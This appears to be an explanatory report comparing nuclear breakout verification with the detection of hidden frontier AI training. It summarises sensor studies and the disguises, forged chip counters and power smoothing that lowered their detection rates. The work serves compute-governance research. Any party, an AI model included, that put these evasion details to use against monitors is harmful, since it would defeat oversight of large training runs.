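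Wolfsthal's reply is good. Air strikes may take only days, but sanctions, negotiations and a Security Council debate take months, so a government with only a few days has few choices besides force. Crisis Group's argument is reasonable for the range it discussed, but it does not apply to 2023 or 2025, when the estimates had fallen to days and the whole breakout might have happened between two inspections.

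The criticism about secret plants is harder to answer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year estimate covered only declared facilities, while the US government had long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

### Fast and open, or slow and secret

Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, distinguishes breakout, a crash program in plants that inspectors visit, from "sneak-out", a secret parallel program. By then, the IAEA had found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six hid activities they should have reported, and none openly seized declared material under inspection. Acton wanted the United States to compromise on centrifuge numbers in return for much greater transparency.

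Inspections may partly explain that record. If states avoid declared plants because they expect inspectors to catch them there, weakening the checks on those plants would make an open dash more attractive. Six cases are also too few to show what a state would do with a large stock of 60% enriched uranium, which none of the states involved had at the time.

A state can combine speed with secrecy. Albright and colleagues describe a "hybrid strategy" in which Iran diverts declared uranium, enriched to 60%, to a small hidden plant. Inspectors might notice the removal quickly, but they would no longer know where to go. A state could also divert declared material slowly, in amounts too small to stand out in the yearly material balance, and more frequent visits would do little to expose that.

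### How often inspectors would have to visit

Inspection frequency matters most when breakout is fast. The Critical Threats Project (2012) reasoned that inspectors would detect an Iranian breakout attempt at Natanz, so Iran would most likely start one between inspections. Inspections are useful only if breakout takes longer than the sum of the wait until the next visit, the time needed to confirm what inspectors found, and the time governments need to act.

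With a breakout time of one year, even monthly visits would leave governments about 11 months to respond, minus the time needed to confirm a breakout. The deal's daily access left them nearly the whole year. With a breakout time of 12 days, an operator who began the day after a monthly visit could finish more than two weeks before the next one. Random timing helps, but if visits averaged one a month, the chance of any falling within those 12 days would be only about one in three. Averaging one visit a week would raise the chance to about 84%.

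The IAEA's standard timeliness goals depend on the type of material and do not become stricter when a state installs more centrifuges. The agency can add visits, as it did at Fordow, but Albright and colleagues thought Iran could still prevent prompt detection by delaying inspectors' access.

Shutting inspectors out is a warning sign, and Brookings expected it to provoke an immediate response, but it doesn't prove that a country is enriching uranium secretly. Iran has kept inspectors away from its enrichment plants since June 2025, and as of October 2026 neither the US government nor the IAEA had publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

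### When the inputs disappeared

In 2021, Iran stopped sharing data from the workshops that make its centrifuges, and analysts began to lose track of how many it had. According to Iran Watch, if Iran had made 10% more of its advanced models than it installed over the next four years, it would have had over 1,300 centrifuges in reserve.

The IAEA last estimated Iran's uranium stock in June 2025 and can no longer establish its size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) adds that the agency cannot report the condition of Iran's centrifuges either, so both numbers in the breakout-time division are now guesses.

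US intelligence agencies still produce a timeline, but it covers the whole path to a bomb. Before June 2025 they put this at three to six months, and afterwards at nine months to a year, according to a May 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Reuters also reported that the later estimate had not changed after two months of renewed war. Outsiders cannot check how much uranium or how many working centrifuges the estimate is based on.

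Iran Watch considered it impossible to predict how long Iran would now need, so it offered scenarios. If Iran could recover most of its uranium and some of its centrifuges, it might make enough material for five weapons within a month of setting up a secret plant. If it could recover little or nothing, this could take several years.

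## What separates a frontier training run from the other work in a data center?

The clearest physical difference is that a frontier run, which produces a model at or near the leading edge, synchronizes thousands of chips for weeks to update a single set of weights. A chat service may use as many chips, but in small groups that exchange almost no data with each other. Much of AI developers' work now falls between these two cases, and an operator who wants to hide a large run can break it up.

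### One step of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each step of pretraining starts with a batch of text divided among groups of chips, and each group has its own copy of the weights. In the forward pass, the chips run the text through the network and predict every next token. In the backward pass, they calculate a gradient for each weight, a number that measures how a small change in that weight would have altered the error in those predictions. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

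Each group has processed different text, so the groups exchange their gradients and average them. A program called the optimizer then uses the averages to adjust the weights, and all the copies are identical again before the next step.

Training needs a lot of memory because the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. The chips store these along with the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state. To save memory, they often discard some intermediate results and recompute them later.

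Training also produces heavy network traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimated it for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient, each group of 128 chips had to send at least 810 GB per step and receive as much. A step took about 6.2 seconds, so each group averaged about 131 GB a second in each direction.

The chips draw close to their maximum power while they calculate, and less while they wait for the exchange. None of them can start the next step until the slowest has finished, because they all need the averaged gradients. The length of a step, as *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) sets it out, is therefore:

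Step time = computing time + communication time

If a cluster alternated between 0.7 seconds of computing and 0.3 seconds of communication, its total power draw would rise and fall once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses about that rate. It relies on a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), in which a large run goes through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second.

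A training run's servers work in step, which makes their combined power draw fluctuate much more. If 100 servers fluctuate independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the total fluctuates only about ten times as much as one server (the square root of 100). If they all rise and fall together, the total fluctuates 100 times as much as one server. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1.

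"Once a second" is only a rough figure. The Llama steps took about six seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the utility Dominion that showed a cycle of about 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a stability problem. Power may also fluctuate faster within a step, at 5 to 30 times a second, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). The length of a step can also change during a run, because an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the run by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours.

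The depth of the swing varies too. Power drops by about 30% on average in Ko and Zhu's model of a large run, but *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) found that power in a real pretraining run was steady except when the chips stopped to save a copy of the weights. A meter that averages over several seconds would smooth out swings that repeat every second. Some software also exchanges gradients while the chips are still calculating, which makes the dips shallower.

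Operators also have an innocent reason to smooth out the regular swings in power draw, since sudden swings can destabilize the grid. EasyRider is designed to do this. An operator whose cluster draws steady power could therefore be training a large model without trying to hide it.

### One request to a finished model

Inference on a customer's request has two stages and doesn't change the model's weights. The chips first process the whole prompt, many tokens at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power for a short time. They cache intermediate results for the prompt, then generate the reply one token at a time. For each new token they have to read the weights and the cache from memory again, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time and power is usually lower.

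A server handles many requests together, and each can join or leave the batch whenever the chips produce another token, so the work has no fixed rhythm. Separate groups of chips also don't wait for each other, so their fluctuations partly cancel.

Because text takes up very little space, 128 chips reading prompts with the Llama model would need only about 85 KB of tokens a second, Scher and Thiergart estimate. Exchanging gradients during training requires about 1.5 million times as much data. The traffic figures in the table are also for groups of 128 chips running that model.

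| Stage | Load on the chips | Memory | Traffic between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | Heavy computation, high power | Weights, intermediate results, gradients | Little |
| Gradient exchange | Mostly waiting, lower power | Gradients | About 131 GB a second, averaged over the step |
| Optimizer update | Brief computation | Rewrites the weights | Little |
| Reading a prompt | Heavy computation, high power, brief | Reads the weights, fills the cache | About 85 KB a second |
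| Generating a reply | Often waiting for memory, lower power | Reads the weights and cache for every token | About 17 KB a second |

### Work that falls in between

Processing a prompt is a forward pass, and it loads a chip much as the forward pass of training does. A service that summarises long documents spends most of its time processing prompts. Over a few milliseconds, a power sensor on one chip might record similar readings for such a service and for a training run. The service has no backward pass or gradient exchange, but their absence becomes noticeable only over a longer period or across more chips.

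Reinforcement learning is harder to identify, because most of a training step can be inference, in which the model generates attempts at a task. Generation took 65 to 72% of the step time in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026). *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it took 70% of the computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. It also reports that memory speed limits generation, as it does in a service for customers, and that one round typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion weights. A power meter could therefore record many minutes of what looks like a chat service, followed by a burst of training.

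The share of time spent on generation varies. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a small project that adapted two existing models to Cantonese. In its main reinforcement stage, generation took 81% of the step time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. In a short earlier stage, the larger model spent only 23% of its time generating and 41% training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists model size, the task, answer length and the cost of grading among the causes of such differences. The main stage of the Cantonese project used 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for all its other training. These figures exclude the original pretraining, but a verifier who counted only the conventional training would have missed most of the project's work.

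Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's answers. Both begin with ordinary inference, which may take place months before the training or in another company's data center. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) recount Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. Those exchanges ran on Anthropic's chips as customer requests.

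Text can carry some of what a model has learned. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) studies the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning as a record, alongside the weights, of what it learned. Inspectors who stopped an operator from taking weights out of a building might still have to worry about the operator taking out this text.

Regulators have a similar problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, found that synthetic data, longer reasoning at inference time and self-play (in which a model learns by competing with itself) had weakened the link between pretraining computation and capability. It recommends that regulators count, by default, all computation that contributes directly to changing a model's weights. This rule is sensible for a developer who keeps honest records, but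 to apply it, an outside inspector would have to know how each batch of model-written text was later used.

Fine-tuning poses the opposite problem. A sensor that recognises training should also recognise fine-tuning, which has the same stages as pretraining but is mostly harmless. Rahman and Tajdari count fine-tuning as training. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it was not designed to distinguish a dangerous run from a hospital adapting a model to its records. Cycle frequency doesn't reliably distinguish fine-tuning from large runs either, because their ranges overlap in Ko and Zhu's model, where fine-tuning has 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second.

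Many small jobs might look like one large training run. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) notes that large sites increasingly run fleets of nearly identical fine-tuning jobs, and asks whether a shared power limit could synchronize them. If it did, a meter for the whole building would record a strong, regular rise and fall in power even though no large model was being trained.

### How developers divide their computing

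The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for a small part of the company's spending on computing. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three developers' total spending on computing for research and development.

| Developer | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
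| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because it includes a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips tend to be busier in a final run than in experiments.

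Inference, the computing used to serve customers, is an additional expense. The press reports behind the OpenAI estimate put it at $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis. On those figures, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's computing budget. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's spending to research and development and $2.7 billion to inference, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

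These proportions may already be out of date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers publish how they allocate their computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that the company's own numbers would probably shift if developers agreed to slow down. An inspector therefore could not raise an alarm every time the proportions differed from last year's.

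The size of the final run can also be misleading. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less computation than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A rule based only on final runs would therefore have ranked GPT-5 lower, but its development as a whole probably used more computation, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

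Most AI data centers are not used mainly for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. These developers may also share buildings. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns one of the five developers, rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Could any one mark identify a frontier run?

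The simplest possible sign of a frontier training run is the number of chips working on one job. Large training runs use thousands of chips for many days, while dozens or a few hundred are enough to serve a model efficiently. This difference helps a cloud provider work out what its customers are doing. The customers are mostly unrelated to each other, so one that rents thousands of linked chips for weeks stands out.

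Scher and Thiergart expect the mark to fail when the verifier is checking a state. A government that controls a data center is in effect its only customer, and it can divide a large run into jobs that look small and unrelated. Even if the records list many customers, the verifier has to assume they could all be working together.

Duration has the same weakness, because an operator can save the weights, end the job and start another from the same point. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 35% of that, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. A job on 10,000 such chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Eleven of these jobs in a row would total about 10^26 operations. A register that listed only the size of each job would show none above the threshold, even though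 together they formed one frontier run.

Network traffic between groups of chips is a better sign of training, because the gradients exchanged in training contain far more data than the tokens sent in inference. Within a group, chips exchange a lot of data during both. Developers can train with far less communication than Meta used. Scher and Thiergart consider a method that exchanges a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, which would reduce the average from 131 GB to about 13 MB a second. That is still about 150 times the traffic that text inference needs. Because the gap is so wide, they propose physical limits on the links between groups, although images and video would need higher limits than text.

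Reinforcement learning also complicates this sign. The chips that generate the model's attempts exchange mainly text with the rest of the cluster, as a chat service would, but they also need updated weights whenever the model changes. An inspector could in principle look for these regular transfers, but a company that often updates its chat model would produce some of the same traffic, though less frequently.

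Numeric format, meaning whether chips store each number in 32, 16, eight or fewer bits, is a poor guide to whether they are doing training or inference. People have sometimes assumed that training needs more bits, but developers have trained large models with eight-bit numbers since at least 2023, and Denain and Wu list MiniMax's M2 as a recent example. A low-precision format may suggest that the work is AI rather than, say, a weather simulation, but it doesn't show which kind of AI work it is.

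The amount of text entering a data center hardly distinguishes training from serving customers. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a group of 128 chips took in about 45 KB of tokens a second while training Llama, about half of what it might read when serving customers. Outgoing data is more useful, because a chat service sends out replies, while a training run can go for weeks without sending out much. But a model writing synthetic data for use in the same building would also send out very little, and an operator could send made-up replies to make a training cluster look like a service. An inspector might notice a copy of the finished weights leaving, since the file would be large (around 810 GB for the Llama model at two bytes per weight), but only after the training was over.

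Training and inference can also differ in how busy the chips are and how much power they draw. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise these differences by making training perhaps 20% less efficient, a loss that a government could accept. Training's repeating cycle is harder to disguise, but Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. Their evidence comes from simulated power data.

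Training changes a model's weights, so the most direct way to detect it would be to monitor the chips' memory for those changes. Scher and Thiergart list this idea but say it is unclear how anyone would build such a monitor or how reliable it would be. Even a perfect monitor would flag harmless fine-tuning and miss a model generating data to train another model elsewhere.

### Why a chip has no enrichment level

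Enrichment level is a property of the uranium itself, so an inspector can measure it without knowing who enriched the uranium or why, but no measurement of a chip can identify frontier training in this way. Suppose two 128-chip groups each spend a day fine-tuning a model on the same data. The models have the same design and number of weights, but one was previously trained with 10^26 operations and the other with 10^23. The two groups' power, memory use and network traffic would be practically identical, yet one would produce a frontier model and the other a much weaker one, because of earlier training on other chips.

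Whether work counts as frontier training depends on the scale of the whole project, the history of its weights and, if the rule concerns weapons, the purpose of the resulting model. An inspector has to add up work across many chips and many weeks, and find out where each job's starting weights came from. Reactor inspectors also need to know the fuel's history, but they can infer it from the caesium and curium that build up inside the fuel. Chips keep no comparable record of past jobs once their memory is cleared.

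Scher and Thiergart discuss a partial remedy for runs that an operator has split up. Each declared run would have to begin with random weights generated from a known starting number, so that the verifier could regenerate the weights and compare them. The operator could then no longer present a later part of a large run as the start of a small one. Fine-tuning always begins with weights from an earlier run, so its declaration would have to trace those weights back to their own random start.

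## How well can sensors recognise training?

In 2026, researchers used sensors to recognise ordinary training on single machines with 97 to 98% accuracy, using either a chip's own counters or a probe on its power cable. Accuracy fell, in one case below 50%, when they disguised the training in a way that was new to the detector. The evidence comes from machines with at most eight chips and from one simulation of a whole data center.

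### Two ways to use a sensor

A verifier can teach a detector to recognise either training or the operator's declared work. Scher and Thiergart described both approaches before anyone had tested them against a cheating operator.

In the first approach, the verifier runs many jobs on its own chips, some permitted, some forbidden, and some forbidden but disguised. It uses labelled sensor recordings of these jobs to fit a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into the same groups. The classifier then has to work on the operator's chips, and on disguises the verifier did not think of.

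In the second approach, which Kimpson calls a signature check, the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's hardware and records each permitted job as it runs there. Afterwards, the verifier raises an alarm whenever the readings stop resembling those recordings. This approach needs no examples of forbidden work, but the recordings must be complete and honestly made.

A classifier flags activity that matches known kinds of training, so it misses unfamiliar kinds. A signature check flags any workload that isn't on an approved list, even if it is legitimate.

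### Counters inside the chip

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier that used counters already built into NVIDIA's chips. Once a second, they read nine values, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use and the data moving between the chip and its host computer. None of these values reveals the model or its training data, and reading them does not noticeably slow the job. They contrast this with WAVE, which reads more detailed counters and makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

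The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center model. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining or video rendering. They had disguised 421 of the training runs. They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as average power and how regularly power rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 400 decision trees, then classified each window.

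The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training. At that rate, inspectors would get more false alarms as they watched more chips. Windows of only five seconds worked almost as well.

Changes over time were essential for recognising training. Rahman and Tajdari also ran 286 non-training jobs on one type of chip. About a third of them (101) had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training, so a verifier who looked only at that ratio would have mistaken them for training.

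The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When fitted to eight types of GPU and tested on the ninth, it classified more than 99% of undisguised work correctly. But a classifier fitted to a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data center chips. A verifier would therefore want examples from a wide range of hardware.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing new disguises and refitting the classifier to catch them. A classifier fitted only to ordinary work missed one disguise completely. After they added examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A real operator would not supply examples in advance, so the more useful test is to fit the classifier to other disguises and then try it on a new one. On that test, its detection rate averaged 95.2% and was 59% in the worst case.

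In the last round, the simulated operator could examine the classifier itself, and detection of the two new kinds of disguise fell to 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer infiltrating the inspectorate and stealing its software, and call it a disaster scenario. But such access may not require infiltration or theft, since a government could insist on examining a detector before it lets inspectors install one.

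Disguises that spread training over several chips were easier to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of them on machines with up to eight GPUs, partly because traffic between the chips provided more evidence. This is encouraging for detecting training on large clusters, but the experiment did not cover traffic between separate machines, which uses different connections.

All of these results assume that the operator cannot falsify the counters, but on current hardware it can. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings, and that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. Their method would need protected counters, a signed connection to the verifier, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

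Monfared and colleagues explore a method that does not use the counters. The verifier sends the chip calculations of known difficulty and times how long it takes to return the results. A chip that is running other work tends to return them late. The researchers describe these timings as indicators, not proofs. A late result suggests that the chip is doing other work but does not show whether that work is training.

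Rahman and Tajdari used a cheap smart plug to check a desktop computer's counters during 49 jobs. The two sets of readings largely agreed for ordinary work. But some disguises made the computer draw 180 to 230 watts outside the chip, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs. The chip's counters did not register that extra power, which is another reason to measure from outside.

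### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a sensor that belongs to the verifier. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire, onto the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. The coil measured changes in the current about ten million times a second. The operator could run anything on the chip but could not edit the readings.

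They made 930 five-second recordings, ten for each workload. The workloads were inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 open-weight models, plus 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training. Memory speed limits this stage, so the chip's arithmetic units have less to do and the current briefly becomes quieter. Almost all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. A verifier could therefore use a much slower and probably cheaper instrument.

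Another 680 recordings used four disguises. When tested on a disguise left out of its training, the classifier still caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a direct test for the brief quiet period raised detection to 98 to 100%.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the new test's threshold using only undisguised recordings, which is good practice. But they designed the test to catch the disguise that had beaten the classifier, so the improved figure is weak evidence that it would catch a new one. The test also added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

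Their inference recordings left out generating replies, which a chat service spends much of its time doing. The models only read prompts, which is the kind of inference most like training. This made the test hard in one respect, but the 97% figure does not estimate how the probe would perform on a chat service.

Kimpson later tested the method on recordings from another experiment on an H200. A classifier fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings completely missed one of three hidden training runs. A second classifier, also fitted to their disguised examples, caught all three but wrongly flagged every window of legitimate prompt reading. The two experiments used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain some of these errors. Inspectors who move a classifier from their own laboratory to an operator's building would also face differences between the two settings.

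### A meter for the whole building

A large cluster would need many probes, so a single meter on the building's power supply would be much more convenient. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 with simulated power data, using a detector for the repeating rise and fall in power that training causes.

The cycle's frequency drifts during a run, so a test for one fixed frequency loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed Viterbi tracking, a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches to follow a faint tone as it drifts.

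The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the frame's typical level. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

Score = (sum of relative strengths along the path − number of bands moved) / number of frames

The relative strengths are natural logarithms. If the best path has an average strength of 1.5 and moves ten bands in total, its score is (54 − 10) / 36, or about 1.22. In one test, the alarm threshold was about 0.91, and a sample of inference scored 0.73. A steady or slowly drifting cycle scores well because the path can follow it with little movement, while random fluctuations score badly because the path has to keep jumping between bands to follow them.

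When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even when the cycle drifted a lot. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The meters that operators already have may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes rack meters at Meta that average over a full second and log a value only every few seconds.

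Some real runs may also cycle too slowly for the tracker. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* cites measured swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds. The tracker covers cycles of up to about 3.3 seconds, but a training step for Llama 3.1 took about six. Faster components of the same swing might still fall within the tracker's range. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

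The tracker still detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings tested, which covered eight ways of hiding training. It detected only 27% of five-minute windows against the strongest concealment found.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so they combined the evidence from successive windows. For each window they calculated p, roughly the share of permitted windows that would score at least as high, and converted it into a number e:

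e = 1 / (2 × √p)

The verifier multiplies these numbers together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that looks like ordinary permitted work usually has an e below 1, which lowers the product. A window with a p of 0.01 has an e of 5, so five of them in a row are enough to raise an alarm. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays at or below one in 1,000 however long the verifier watches.

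After a day, this test had detected 87% of the runs that used the strongest concealment. Most of the other 13% would probably have gone undetected however long the verifier watched, even over the weeks that a frontier run lasts, because the evidence against them did not grow over time.

The simulation's training model has a solid basis, but its inference model has a weaker one. The training model comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* and draws on published measurements. Its profiles resemble public power traces, but companies keep facility-scale recordings private, which prevented a proper numerical comparison. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measured power.

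Work other than training can also set off the tracker. Classifiers built on the tracker and similar measurements labelled three simulated activities as training in at least 97% of recordings: a chip's power controller, a repetitive non-AI program, and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. They did the same for a program that goes through every stage of training and then discards the result. No power meter could tell that program from real training, because the two draw the same power.

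### Recording only the declared work

On 24 November 2026, Kimpson published the first test of a signature check with an external sensor. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe on one H200. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million weights.

The software, an isolation forest, learned only from recordings of declared work: reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. It repeatedly divides the recorded data at random. If only a few divisions are needed to separate a new reading from the rest, the reading is unusual and gets a high score. The alarm threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a second set of recordings exceed. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed it.

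In a day of test recordings, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them by Kimpson's count, which includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. For the other 141, the median delay was three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarms while the model was generating replies, but half an hour is too short to rule out a true rate of several false alarms an hour.

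Kimpson also ran a classifier on the same recordings, and it too detected all 188 episodes. The test favoured the classifier, because Kimpson had fitted it on the same chip that it monitored. The signature check did equally well without being fitted to any examples of training.

When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarm. The signature check's alarms would be correct under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but would waste inspectors' time under one that restricts only training.

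The check also depends heavily on its reference recordings, and Kimpson found that bad ones can cause two kinds of failure. In one, the monitor raises so many false alarms that it is useless, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong. This happened when the recordings left out idle time, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle.

The other failure gives no warning. In one test, the recordings used to teach the software what was normal contained no idle time, but the recordings used to set the alarm threshold did. The software therefore treated idle time as very unusual, which pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so a verifier would have had no reason to doubt it. A dishonest operator could cause the same kind of failure by corrupting the recordings, and a small amount of corruption was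 enough.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. With a short reference recording from one day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of reply generation on other days, compared with 11% on the same day. The verifier should also run some known training occasionally to check that the alarm works. A monitor with good recordings flagged all of the known training, while one that was failing silently flagged 0.17%. But in another test with corrupted recordings, the monitor flagged over 99% of ordinary training and missed a better-hidden run. The known training therefore has to be as hard to detect as the work the verifier is worried about.

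Inspectors at a centrifuge plant can check their enrichment monitor's calibration against a laboratory sample of the gas. A verifier has no comparable sample of a computing job, so they would need another way to confirm what the chip was doing while the probe recorded it.

### What concealment costs

A sensor can be useful even if an operator can hide a training run from it. If hiding the run makes it much slower or more expensive, the operator needs more chips or more time, and both increase the risk of discovery.

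| Study | Detection of the hardest disguise | Measured cost of the disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 43% | None given |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 48–88%, or 98–100% with the added test | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs over a day | 93% more computation for the strongest |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of windows | None given |

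The detection rates cannot be used to rank the methods, because each study tested different disguises. Kimpson did not include the disguise that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier experiments, and did not let the operator adapt to the detector, so the near-perfect result in the last row may partly reflect an easier test.

On the same chips, losing 28% of training speed makes a run take about 1.4 times as long, and losing 69% makes it take more than three times as long. Needing 93% more computation nearly doubles the running time, so a 30-day run would take about 58 days. All three penalties exceed the 20% loss of efficiency that Scher and Thiergart thought an operator might need to accept.

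The 93% figure comes from training a model with 30 million weights on a single chip. Careful tuning reduced it to 81%. Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question how high the figure would be at frontier scale or with strategies they did not try.

Meta's experience suggests that a developer could hide training from a building's power meter while losing far less performance. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150-megawatt Meta data center with about 83,000 GB200 chips, where training caused large swings in the site's power. Meta smoothed the swings to protect the grid and its own equipment. This removed the training pulses from the site's power readings and reduced performance by less than 3%.

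Nobody has run the tracker on Meta's smoothed data. It looks for any cycle that stands out from its surroundings, however small, so it might still find one. But Kimpson and colleagues did not model smoothing strong enough to flatten the load completely. Until someone tests this, the 93% penalty applies only to one kind of concealment and can't be treated as the minimum for hiding a run from the meter. Moving the meter closer to the chips would help against some kinds of smoothing but not all.

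### What these experiments leave untested

None of the four studies measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight, the two probe experiments used one each, and the facility study was a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) may help a little because it publishes detailed recordings of GPU power over time, whereas most earlier work reported only total energy.

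A large cluster might be easier to monitor than a single chip, because synchronized swings add up and the chips exchange more data. But it would also contain cooling equipment, failing parts and many unrelated jobs, which could make monitoring harder. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

The data also lack a varied commercial load. Rahman and Tajdari list services with many simultaneous users among the main gaps in their data. Kimpson's reference covered three activities of one model, while a cloud company may serve hundreds of models and update them often. Each new kind of work could need another supervised recording, and Kimpson did not measure how quickly the number of recordings would grow.

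None of the four studies tested reinforcement learning, which may be the most serious gap. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured its power draw while developing Olmo 3, a family of open models. The chips that generated the model's attempts drew about 600 watts each and did work "functionally identical" to serving a model on a large scale. The chips that updated the weights drew 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about 75% of their time waiting.

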